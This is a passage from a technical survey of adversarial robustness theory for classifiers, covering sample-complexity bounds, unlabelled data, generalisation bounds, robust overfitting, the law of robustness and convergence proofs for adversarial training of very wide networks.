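Their lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. It holds when θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and s = c₁·d^(1/4), where c₁ is a constant. If n ≤ c₃·r²√d/ln d, where c₃ is also a constant, the expected adversarial error is at least ½·(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than always giving the same answer. The two bounds differ by a factor of order ln d.

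The proof of the lower bound starts with what the learner knows about θ after n examples, which is a normal distribution around an estimate z. New positive inputs are then normal with mean z, and new negative inputs are normal with mean −z and the same spread. If no coordinate of z exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution given the training data, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The coordinates of z have standard deviation √(n/(s² + n)), so they are all small when n is far below s². The perturbations depend on the training data but not on the classifier, so the same two work against every learning algorithm.

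The lower bound is weak at ordinary dimensions. With r = 0.25 and s = 0.6·d^(1/4), it rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches about a million. It is still useful because it shows that the √d growth does not come from a poor choice of algorithm.

The growth depends on the distribution. In a second model, each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label's pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for a low clean error, and linear classifiers again need many more for a low adversarial error. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding layer to networks for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and the networks needed far fewer examples to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, the rounding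 layer made no significant difference.

### Inputs without labels

Labels are expensive, and much of what the extra examples supply does not depend on them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this in the same Gaussian model. They set the spread so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. If r²√(d/n₀) is large enough, either of the following gives an expected adversarial error of at most 0.1%:

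- 4·n₀·r²√(d/n₀) labelled examples;
- n₀ labelled examples and 288·n₀·r²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

The second method is self-training. The learner fits a classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs multiplied by their guessed labels. Many guesses are wrong, but more are right, so the average is a positive multiple of θ plus noise that shrinks as the sample grows. Multiplying a classifier's weights by a positive number does not change its direction, so the wrong guesses increase the number of inputs needed by only a constant factor. Irrelevant inputs increase it more. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the two classes, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and so 1/α² times as many in total.

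Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split adversarial risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and estimated the stability part from unlabelled inputs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave.

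For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled images, guessed their labels with an ordinary network, and trained with the TRADES penalty. Compared with TRADES without the extra images, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged data set gave 0% accuracy under attack, so extra inputs help against attacks only when the training also promotes stability. On photographs of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

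These figures are old. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods that train on images generated by diffusion models. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 this way in 2024.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more training data can lower an adversarially trained model's clean error, raise it, or make it rise and fall in turn. The error can rise because more data brings the model closer to the minimiser of adversarial risk. That minimiser can have a higher clean risk than other classifiers, as in the earlier example of two classes with different variances.

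### Bounds that hold for a whole class of predictors

Outside such solvable models, theorists usually bound R_r − R̂_r for all predictors in a class at once. The standard tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. Let u_1, …, u_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. The complexity of a class of losses on a given sample is

E[max over f of (1/n)·Σ u_i·ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)].

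If losses lie between 0 and 1, with high probability the risk of every f in the class is at most the sum of its average training loss, twice the expected complexity, and a term of order 1/√n. For adversarial risk, we replace each loss with its maximum over inputs within distance r.

In 2019 Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett worked out the effect of this replacement for linear classifiers. Under a max-norm attack, the worst-case score of an example is y·(w·x) − r·Σ|w_j|. Let ū be the average of the random signs. Multiplying the worst-case scores by the signs and averaging gives the usual clean expression minus ū·r·Σ|w_j|. When ū is negative, the extra term is positive and can be made large by choosing weights with a large Σ|w_j|.

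If the limit on the weights is a Euclidean length of at most W, the largest possible sum is W√d. The average of |ū| is about 0.8/√n, and ū is negative half the time, so the extra term is about

0.4·r·W·√(d/n).

The adversarial complexity is at least the larger of the clean complexity and this term, and at most their sum, so a better analysis cannot remove the √d. If we limit Σ|w_j| itself to W, the extra term is only about 0.4·r·W/√n, regardless of the dimension.

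How much the √d matters depends on the size of the inputs. If each coordinate of x has a typical size of 1, then x has length about √d and the clean complexity is already of order W√(d/n), so an attack with r = 0.05 adds little. If the inputs have length 1 whatever d is, the clean complexity is at most W/√n. With d = 10,000 and r = 0.05, the extra term is then about twice that bound.

The inner maximum is harder to handle for networks because the worst perturbation depends on all the layers. Chu notes that the bounds of Awasthi and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2022) grow with the network's depth and width as well as its weights.

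Another bound by Xiao and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues restate, uses the PAC-Bayes method. This method compares a trained network with copies whose weights have small random errors. Take a ReLU network with k layers of h neurons, whose inputs have length at most b, and an adversary with Euclidean radius r. Count a training example as correct only if, everywhere within r, the right class has a score at least γ above every other class. With high probability, the adversarial error on new inputs exceeds this stricter training error by at most a term of order

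√( (b + r)²·k²·h·ln(kh)·Φ / (γ²n) ),

apart from a small confidence term. Here Φ is the product of the squared largest singular values of the weight matrices, times the sum over layers of ‖W_l‖_F²/‖W_l‖₂². (‖W_l‖₂ is the largest singular value of layer l, and ‖W_l‖_F is the root of the sum of its squared entries.)

The clean version of the bound differs only in having b in place of b + r. This is because if small errors in the weights change the output by less than γ/4 at every input of length up to b + r, they also change the lowest and highest outputs within any ball of radius r by less than γ/4. An earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues depended on the attack method and contained an extra factor that could be very large.

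A CIFAR-10 image typically has a Euclidean length of nearly 30, and a max-norm shift of 8/255 has a length of up to 1.7. With weights and margin fixed, such an attack therefore raises the bound by about 6%, but in the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues the adversarial gap was several times the clean gap. The bound can explain this only if adversarially trained networks have larger weights or smaller margins. Jin and colleagues allow the random errors in the weights to be correlated and derive a training penalty from the resulting bound.

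### When the best learner must leave the class

Uniform bounds are a reason to choose the predictor in the class with the lowest adversarial training loss. For clean risk under the 0-1 loss, minimizing the ordinary training loss works whenever the class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that minimizing the adversarial training loss can fail to give low adversarial risk, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

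The counterexample uses 3m inputs, all with label +1 and too far apart for their perturbations to overlap. The class contains one classifier for every choice of m vulnerable inputs. Each classifier outputs −1 at one point within the attack radius of each of its vulnerable inputs, and +1 everywhere else. All the classifiers are correct on clean data, and because no two of them output −1 at the same point, the VC dimension is at most 1.

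Now let the data come only from the 2m inputs where one particular classifier is safe, so that this classifier has zero adversarial risk. A learner that sees m examples can pick a classifier that is safe on all of them, but that classifier will be vulnerable on m inputs the learner has not seen. The learner cannot tell which unseen inputs can occur in the data, and on average at least half of the vulnerable ones can, so its expected adversarial risk is at least ¼. Combining such constructions for every m gives one class that no learner restricted to the class can learn, however large the sample.

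A learner that may leave the class can answer +1 everywhere and never be wrong. More generally, Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may combine several predictors by majority vote. However, their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and they give no efficient algorithm for finding the vote. The theorem also allows arbitrary sets of perturbations, so it does not show that ordinary networks under a max-norm attack face the same obstacle.

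### Stability and robust overfitting

Another approach is to analyze the training algorithm instead of the class of predictors. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the learned predictor's loss at any input by at most β. The expected gap between risk and training loss is then at most β.

In 2016 Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded β for stochastic gradient descent by coupling two training runs whose data sets differ in a single example. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, with slope at most L, and the step size η is small. A step on a shared example cannot move the two runs' weights further apart. A step on the differing example, which is drawn with probability 1/n, can move them at most 2ηL further apart. After T steps, the expected difference in loss is at most 2L²ηT/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

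Adversarial training breaks the step on shared examples. The adversary responds to the current weights, so the two runs may perturb the same example differently. In a linear classifier, a weight of +0.001 makes the adversary shift that coordinate one way by r, and a weight of −0.001 makes it shift the other way. The worst-case loss therefore has kinks as a function of the weights, even if the original loss is smooth. Let κ be the largest change in the weight gradient per unit change of the input. The two perturbed copies are at most 2r apart, which can add 2ηκr to the distance at every step. The bound becomes

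ηT·(2L²/n + 2Lκr).

Xiao, Fan and colleagues derived a bound of this form in 2022. Its second term does not shrink as n increases, and it grows with every step of training. Because this is an upper bound, it allows the gap to widen during training but does not prove that the gap will widen.

Experiments had already shown this widening. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter measured networks' adversarial error throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm radius of 8/255, the error on test images fell to about 43% soon after the first cut in the step size, then climbed to about 51% by the end, while the error on training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several data sets. Stopping training at the best point, chosen with held-out images, gave about the same adversarial error as TRADES, so part of the progress that researchers had credited to new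 training methods may have come from when they stopped training.

Later work reduced robust overfitting without fully explaining it. Chen and colleagues (2021) smoothed both the network's outputs and its weights during training. Yu and colleagues (2022) traced much of the overfitting to perturbed examples on which the network already had a low loss, and changed the training to counteract it. The stability bound cannot explain that finding because it treats all examples alike. Li and Li (2025) attribute robust overfitting to the network learning a general rule for clean inputs while memorising the perturbed training examples.

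### The law of robustness

Memorisation has a price in smoothness, which Bubeck and Sellke quantified in 2021. If a model with p parameters fits noisy labels, then up to constants and logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant is at least

√(nd/p).

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the labels are noisy, so that even E[y | x] has a positive squared loss, and the model's training loss is below that level by a fixed amount. Second, the parameters are bounded, and a given change in them can change the output only by a limited amount. Third, the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, come from a mixture of distributions that are each as concentrated as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, so that under each one a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its mean by much more than L/√d.

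The bound comes from a counting argument. For the training error to fall below the noise level, the model's outputs must correlate with the label noise. For one function chosen in advance, that correlation is an average of n terms of size about L/√d, so it fluctuates by about L/√(nd). It reaches a fixed level with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to reach that level only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

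CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. If we ignore constant factors, a model with 10 million parameters that fits noisy labels there has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.9, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires about 150 million parameters. A smooth fit requires a large model, but the theorem does not guarantee that training a large model will produce a smooth fit. The theorem also has no direct implication for the adversarial risk on new inputs, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke left as an open problem.

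Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, claim to solve it. Let v be the variance of the label noise, and suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and a clean training loss of at most v − a. By the Lipschitz property,

R̂_r(f) ≤ v − a + 2L·r·√v + L²r².

No predictor has an adversarial risk below v, so a smooth predictor that fits the noise must have a gap R_r − R̂_r of at least a − 2L·r·√v − L²r². With v = 0.25, a = 0.2 and L·r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09.

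They then ask how large L must be for such a gap to occur. The highest and lowest values of f within distance r of an input are also functions with Lipschitz constant L, and the worst squared loss occurs at one of the two, so the class of worst-case losses has at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of clean losses. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, that complexity is of order L·n^(−1/d) in high dimension, so L must be at least of order n^(1/d). Wu and colleagues found the same order for clean training in 2023.

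The number of parameters p no longer appears, because the argument covers every Lipschitz function and not only those that a given network can represent. The theorem connects smoothness to robust generalisation but does not settle what role network size plays.

Mandal and colleagues also trained 100 networks on handwritten digits, with the number of examples n between 1,000 and 10,000 and the number of parameters p between 25,000 and 2.4 million. Each network's steepest slope between any two training images grew like n^0.16·p^0.03. In the formula √(nd/p), the exponents are 0.5 for n and −0.5 for p. In n^(1/d), the exponent of n is 0.1 if the digits effectively have ten dimensions.

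The experiment does not refute Bubeck and Sellke. Their formula is a lower limit, which a trained network may exceed by any amount, and it assumes noisy labels, which the digit data mostly lack. The steepest measured slope also tends to grow with n because a larger sample contains closer pairs of different digits. The experiment used ordinary training and did not measure the networks' adversarial error.

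### Guarantees from optimal transport

Most of these bounds are loose. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) instead seek the exact distribution of the error. They study the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach, both for the true distribution and for a sample of n examples. The earlier results on optimal transport express this risk as a coupling problem between the classes.

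With a hard limit on each perturbation, a small change in the data can cause a large change in the lowest adversarial risk. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the adversary move each point by up to 1, summed over its two coordinates. All three can reach the origin, where the best classifier can only guess, so the risk is ⅔. If the third point moves to (−1.001, 0), it can no longer meet the others, and the risk drops to ⅓. The lowest risk on a sample could therefore be very different from the lowest risk on the distribution it came from. To avoid this, Kim and Kwon let the adversary move inputs any distance but subject to a penalty, such as (distance/r)^q with q > 1. As q grows, the penalty approaches a hard limit at r.

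Under this smoother rule, the lowest adversarial risk on a sample is approximately normal around its expected value for large n, with a standard deviation of order 1/√n. Its variance, multiplied by n, is approximately that of a function g(x, y), which measures how much the risk changes if the distribution puts slightly more probability on (x, y). The theorem requires g to be unique, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes whose inputs have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal attack leaves some inputs unpaired.

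However, the expected value on a sample generally differs from the true value, and the theorem does not bound the difference. A second central limit theorem removes this bias by adding the same random noise to the sample and to the true distribution. A confidence interval based on it covers the lowest adversarial risk of the noisy distribution, not of the original one.

They prove that the adversarial risk of the sample-optimal classifier, under the same penalty rule, exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the W₁ distance between the sample and the distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected excess with n examples is at most of order n^(−1/d). With ten coordinates and 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.40, while 1/√n is 0.01. If the inputs lie near a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d. The guarantee applies to the classifier that is optimal for the sample among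 all possible classifiers, not to a network found by gradient descent.

If the true distribution lies within the same W₁ distance ε of the sample, a given network's true risk is at most its highest risk over all distributions that close. Chu gives upper and lower bounds on this worst-case risk. The upper bound is the concave curve from the first section, which for the 0-1 loss depends on the correctly classified training input nearest the boundary. The lower bound is an average in which an input at distance t from the boundary contributes min(1, ε/t), because the adversary can move that fraction of its probability across the boundary.

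Suppose a network classifies 1,000 training inputs correctly, with one of them 0.001 from the boundary and the rest at distance 1. For ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 1.1% and the upper bound is 100%. The true worst case is also 1.1%, since the budget is enough to move the near input and about ten of the others across the boundary. Either figure is a guarantee for new data only if ε is at least as large as the distance between the sample and the distribution, which again shrinks only like n^(−1/d).

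Chu also uses these curves to bound how much an attack raises the Rademacher complexity of a network. The bound depends on how quickly the losses in the class can rise with distance, and does not explicitly include the network's depth or width. In his classification experiments, the difference between adversarial and clean complexity did not grow sharply as the networks became deeper or wider, although the earlier bounds suggest it would.

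## Adversarial training of very wide networks

A bound on R_r − R̂_r is useful only if training makes the adversarial training loss R̂_r small. This is hard to guarantee for neural networks because the loss is not convex in the weights, and the adversary changes the training inputs at every step in response to the current weights. Yet Madry and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training of wide networks reaches a low training loss.

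*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) took a first step towards explaining this, but its proof needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the dependence on d to a polynomial. Both proofs work in the tangent-kernel regime (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), where the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training.

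### The frozen-pattern network

Zhang and colleagues study a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ a_s · max(0, w_s·x + b_s), summed over the neurons s = 1, …, m.

Each outer weight a_s is randomly either +m^(−1/3) or −m^(−1/3). The offsets b_s and the initial entries of the inner weight vectors w_s are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/m. Training changes only the w_s. All inputs, including the perturbed ones, have length 1 and a last coordinate of ½.

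A neuron is active at x if w_s·x + b_s is positive, and the set of active neurons is the activation pattern at x. Suppose that training never changed any pattern. Each active neuron would then contribute a_s·(w_s·x + b_s) and each inactive one nothing, so the output would be linear in the weights. The frozen-pattern network has this property by construction:

g(x) = Σ a_s · (w_s − w_s(0))·x, summed over the neurons that are active at x under the starting weights w_s(0).

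The function g is the first-order Taylor expansion of f in the weights, without the starting output, which is close to zero. It is linear in the weights but not in x, because different inputs have different patterns. A convex loss applied to g is therefore convex in the weights, so gradient descent on g cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The behaviour of gradient descent depends on the data only through the tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's weight gradients at two inputs.

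A wide network can fit its data with very small changes in the weights because the effects of these changes add up across many neurons. With a million neurons, each outer weight has size 0.01. If every w_s moves by 0.0001 in a helpful direction, the output can change by up to 10^6 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1. In general, moving each w_s in a network of m neurons by K·m^(−2/3) can change the output by up to K, whatever the width.

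### Few neurons change sign

At a given input, w_s(0)·x + b_s is normal with variance 2/m, so its typical size is about m^(−1/2). Since x has length 1, moving w_s by some distance changes this sum by at most that distance. If no neuron moves further than K·m^(−2/3), only neurons whose sums start within K·m^(−2/3) of zero can switch on or off. The fraction of such neurons is on the order of K·m^(−2/3)/m^(−1/2) = K·m^(−1/6). Including the constant factor 1/√π from the normal density, this is about 6% for a million neurons and K = 1.

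Each of these K·m^(5/6) neurons adds at most about m^(−1/3) × K·m^(−2/3) = K/m to the difference between f and g. The total difference at x is therefore of order K²·m^(−1/6), a bound that also covers the starting output.

In ordinary training, f and g need to be close only at the n training inputs, which are fixed before the random starting weights are chosen. An adversary picks new inputs at every step, after seeing weights that depend on the random start, so f and g must be close at every input the adversary could choose. Zhang and colleagues prove this by covering the set of possible inputs with a grid of spacing about 1/m, which takes about e^(d·ln m) points. The probabilities of failure at all the grid points must add up to a small number.

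Earlier proofs for ordinary training bounded the failure probability at one input by something like e^(−(ln m)²). Multiplied by the number of grid points, about e^(d·ln m), this bound is small only if ln m exceeds d, which requires a width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that the failure probability is at most about e^(−m^(1/3)). The product is then small if m^(1/3) exceeds d·ln m, which requires a width of order d³, up to logarithms. Between grid points, an input can shift by 1/m and switch about √m neurons in g. Each neuron changes g by at most K/m, so g changes by no more than about K/√m.

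### The gradient-coupling lemma

Adversarial training follows the gradient of f, but the convexity argument applies to g. The proof therefore couples the two gradients by evaluating them at the same weights and the same perturbed inputs. (For poisoned data, Wang and colleagues instead compare gradients at a clean input and its altered copy.) Suppose that no neuron has moved further than m^(−15/24). Then, with high probability over the starting weights:

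- at most order n·m^(7/8) neurons have changed sign at one or more of the n perturbed inputs;
- the gradients of f and g differ by at most order n·m^(13/24), where the difference is the sum over neurons of the lengths of the individual differences.

The exponents follow from the scaling of the network. A neuron can change sign at a given input only if its sum starts within m^(−15/24) of zero, which has probability of order m^(−15/24)/m^(−12/24) = m^(−1/8). The probability that this happens at at least one of the n inputs is at most n times as large, so the expected number of such neurons, out of m, is at most of order n·m^(7/8). Each neuron's gradient has length at most m^(−1/3), the size of its outer weight, so the total difference is at most of order n·m^(21/24 − 8/24) = n·m^(13/24).

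(The proof of the lemma compares only the activation patterns, as if the loss had the same slope at the outputs of f and g. This can fail for a loss with a kink, such as the absolute error. Using the slope at the output of f throughout the convexity argument avoids the problem and adds an error of at most |f − g|.)

Gao and colleagues bound the second derivatives of the network with respect to its weights, holding the perturbed input fixed, instead of counting sign changes. For ReLU networks with H hidden layers, they have to pull the weights back towards their initial values after every update, which practitioners do not do. Their proof for a two-layer network with a smooth activation function does not need this extra step.

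### Gradient descent against a changing loss

Gao and colleagues treat adversarial training as a problem in online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function at every step. Let W_t be the weights at step t, and L_t(W) the average loss of the frozen-pattern network on the inputs that the adversary chooses at that step. For any fixed weights W*, a gradient step of size η gives

‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η·⟨∇L_t(W_t), W_t − W*⟩ + η²·‖∇L_t(W_t)‖².

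By convexity, L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) is at most the inner product in the middle. When we add these equations over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel. If G is the largest gradient length, then

average of L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ ‖W_0 − W*‖²/(2ηT) + η·G²/2.

The left-hand side is the average regret, which is the learner's average loss minus that of W*. The bound holds for any inputs the adversary chooses, even if it sees W_t first.

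Suppose each neuron of W* is within K·m^(−2/3) of its starting position. Then ‖W_0 − W*‖² is at most K²·m^(−1/3), and G² is at most m^(1/3). With η = ε·m^(−1/3) and T = K²/ε² steps, each term on the right is at most ε/2. For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, this takes 10,000 steps. Following the gradient of f instead of that of g adds an error of at most the difference between the two gradients times the largest distance between a neuron of W_t and the same neuron of W*.

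For a sufficiently wide network, the average adversarial training loss over the T steps is therefore at most the worst-case training loss of W*, plus a term of order ε. This bound covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one. Because the bound holds for the average, it also holds for the step with the lowest loss, but not necessarily for the last step.

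### A robust network near the starting weights

The regret bound is useful only if some weights W* close to the initial weights have a low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues get such weights from the tangent kernel, which can approximate any continuous function with a suitable activation function. Approximating a general function of d coordinates can require exponentially large weights, so they describe their result as only qualitative guidance. Zhang and colleagues point out that for the squared ReLU, the width and the number of steps are both (1/ε)^(Ω(d)), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to d.

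Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the training inputs are well separated. Let every two of them be at least D apart, with D greater than 2r, and define γ = D·(D − 2r). They look for a function of the form

f*(x) = Σ y_i · q(x_i·x), summed over the training examples,

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within r of x_i, and close to 0 when x is at least D − r from x_i. A perturbed copy of x_i is within r of x_i and at least D − r from every other training input, so f* gives it nearly the right label.

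For vectors of length 1, x_i·x = 1 − ‖x_i − x‖²/2. The polynomial must therefore fall from 1 to 0 as its argument drops from 1 − r²/2 to 1 − (D − r)²/2, an interval of length γ/2. A degree of (24/γ)·ln(48n/ε) is enough. Random inputs in high dimension are about 1.22 apart, so with D = 1.22 and r = 0.05, γ is about 1.4. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a degree of about 228 is then enough. If D is 0.2 instead, γ is 0.02 and the bound rises to nearly 16,000.

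To represent f*, the proof assigns m/n neurons to each training example and changes only their weights on the constant last coordinate. The frozen-pattern network then becomes a weighted sum of random step functions, one for each neuron. The required weight changes grow exponentially with the degree of q. That degree is proportional to ln(n/ε)/γ, so the changes grow like a power of n/ε with an exponent proportional to 1/γ. The dimension d enters the proof only through the grid over inputs. The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/γ), so it is still exponential in 1/γ.

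When r is zero, ordinary training needs a width that is only polynomial in 1/D, but Zhang and colleagues note that their bound does not reduce to this. They examined 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that few had a close neighbour, so they consider the separation assumption reasonable. The few close pairs could be left out of the training set, though the network might then make errors on those images.

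Robust fitting requires a larger model than ordinary fitting. Gao and colleagues consider model classes that can fit any labels on n inputs more than 2r apart and keep each label the same within r of its input. Such a class has a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension. Without the robustness requirement, some network classes with a VC dimension of order n·ln n are enough. The product nd also appears in Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

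### How wide the network must be

The lemma's count of sign changes, n·m^(7/8), is below the number of neurons m only if m exceeds n^8. For 1,000 training examples, that is 10^24 neurons, ignoring constants. The gradient bound, n·m^(13/24), is informative only above the same width, because the gradient itself has a summed length of up to m·m^(−1/3) = m^(16/24), which is larger than the bound only if m exceeds n^8.

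Counting sign changes separately at each input removes the n^8. The lemma treats a neuron's whole gradient as wrong if the neuron changes sign at any of the n perturbed inputs. But the gradient is an average over examples, so one sign change affects only one of its n terms. At most order m^(7/8) neurons change sign at any single input, and averaging over the inputs gives a gradient difference of order m^(13/24), without the factor n.

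Another condition in the theorem is much stricter. In each step, a neuron moves by at most η·m^(−1/3). Over all T steps it can therefore move by up to (K²/ε)·m^(−2/3), which must not exceed the m^(−15/24) allowed by the lemma. This requires

m ≥ (K²/ε)^24.

The proof gives each example only m/n neurons, which must move about n times as far as they would if all m neurons were used for that example, so K is at least of order n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the required width is at least 10^168, so the theorem does not explain why adversarial training works for networks of practical size. It does show that, for a fixed separation, neither the changing inputs nor the non-convex loss forces an exponential dependence on d.

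For deep networks, Gao and colleagues' result requires a width of order K^9·H^16/ε^7, or d² if that is larger, just to guarantee that training does nearly as well as the best network near initialization. Greater depth can only weaken this bound. K again depends on how far the weights must move to fit the data robustly.

### From training loss to risk

These theorems bound the adversarial training loss R̂_r, not the adversarial risk R_r. If the attack never lowers the loss on an example, a low adversarial training loss also implies a low clean training loss. But bounding the risk on new inputs, even the clean risk R_0, requires a separate generalisation bound.

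The standard Rademacher bound on risk exceeds 1 here, so it is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The weights of W* are within Euclidean distance K·m^(−1/6) of the starting weights, and the gradient of the output has length at most m^(1/6). This limits the Rademacher complexity of the frozen-pattern networks within that distance to at most K/√n, but K is at least of order n in the proof. Gao and colleagues leave robust generalisation open, and observe that in experiments extra capacity reduces the adversarial training loss much more than the adversarial risk.

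Long training may increase the adversarial risk. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026), Fu and Wang proved in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes tangent-kernel networks less robust. This matches the robust overfitting that Rice, Wong and Kolter had observed. It does not contradict the convergence theorems, which concern only the training loss.

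*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit training data with noisy labels and still have near-optimal clean and adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate. Whether the risk stays near-optimal also depends on how noisy the labels are and on the distribution of the inputs.

### Ordinary training on noisy labels

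Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study the linearised network trained without an adversary. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds the weights closest to the starting weights among all those that fit every noisy label exactly. Under their conditions, the clean excess risk goes to zero as n grows, but the adversarial excess risk goes to infinity for any fixed attack radius.

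A linear example shows how this happens. Let the labels be pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the best predictor is zero everywhere and no adversary can change its output. Take n = 10,000 examples with d = 1,000,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 0.0001. Every input then has a squared length of about 100, and different inputs are nearly perpendicular.

The shortest weight vector that fits the labels is approximately the sum of the vectors y_i·x_i/100, and its squared length is about 10,000/100 = 100. Random new inputs hardly overlap with the noise memorised in this vector, so the output on a new input has a variance of only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, which is also the clean excess risk. An adversary with r = 0.1, a hundredth of the length of an input, can shift the input directly along the weight vector and change the output by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The adversarial excess risk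 is therefore about 1.17, more than 100 times the clean excess risk.

In this example, the clean excess is n/d and the adversarial excess is at least r²·n divided by the squared length of an input. When n is far below d but far above the squared length, the clean excess is small and the adversarial excess is large. Hao and Zhang's conditions for the network are similar. The mean squared length of an input must grow faster than n^(3/4) but more slowly than n, d must grow faster than n, and the width must grow faster than d². The variance of the inputs must also be spread over many weak directions.

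The divergence can be slow. In Hao and Zhang's example, d is n² and ℓ grows like n^(4/5), so their lower bound on the adversarial excess grows like r²·n^(1/5). Increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million examples multiplies this bound by 2.5. Their upper bound on the clean excess contains a term proportional to n^(−1/8), and n^(−1/8) is still 0.18 at a million examples.

The result requires noise in the labels. For a linear predictor trained on noiseless labels, the shortest solution is a projection of the true weight vector, so it cannot be longer than that vector. A ridge penalty also shortens the weights, but Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the clean excess risk larger than that of the unpenalised predictor by a factor that grows without limit. The clean excess risk can still go to zero, but more slowly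 than without the penalty.

### Interpolation and early stopping in a fixed dimension

Hou and colleagues argue that these assumptions effectively reduce the tangent-kernel network to a linear model. They instead fix the input dimension d and draw inputs from the cube [0, 1]^d with a density that is positive and bounded everywhere. The labels have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, a fully trained network with at least two hidden layers has an adversarial excess risk of at least order ln(n·r^d) when n·r^d is large.

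The logarithm comes from the largest label noise among the training inputs near a test input. Up to a constant factor, N = n·r^d training inputs lie within distance r of the test input. The trained network reproduces the noisy label at each of them, so the adversary can move the test input to the one with the largest noise. The largest of N normal errors is about σ√(2·ln N), and its square grows like σ²·ln N. With 1,000 training inputs within reach, the largest error is about 3.2σ, which gives a squared error of about 10σ² if the true function varies little over that distance. The same argument applies to any method that fits noisy labels exactly.

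For small r, the theorem requires a very large sample. With r = 0.05, n·r^d reaches 1 at 3.2 million examples when d = 5 and at about 10^13 examples when d = 10.

A predictor with low clean risk can still have high perturbed risk. In 2023 Haas and colleagues constructed a kernel whose fully trained predictor fits every noisy label, yet whose clean excess risk goes to zero, even in a fixed dimension. They added a narrow spike of width n^(−3/d) to the tangent kernel. The predictor can then fit the noise with spikes that together cover only about n × n^(−3) = n^(−2) of the cube, so a random test input almost never lands on one. Hou and colleagues prove that an adversary who can move inputs onto the spikes still causes an error of order ln(n·r^d).

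Stopping the training early avoids the problem. Suppose the true function has smoothness β in the Sobolev sense, roughly that its derivatives up to order β have finite mean square, and β is greater than d/2. Hou and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a very wide network, stopped at time n^((d+1)/(2β+d)), has an adversarial excess risk of at most order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2·min(1, β)).

No method can guarantee a better order over all such functions. The first term is the usual clean rate. The second arises because the true function itself changes within distance r. The early-stopped network is smooth enough that its own changes add at most a term of the same order. Ordinary training can thus be as robust as possible, up to constants, without using perturbed inputs. However, the stopping time depends on β, which is usually unknown.

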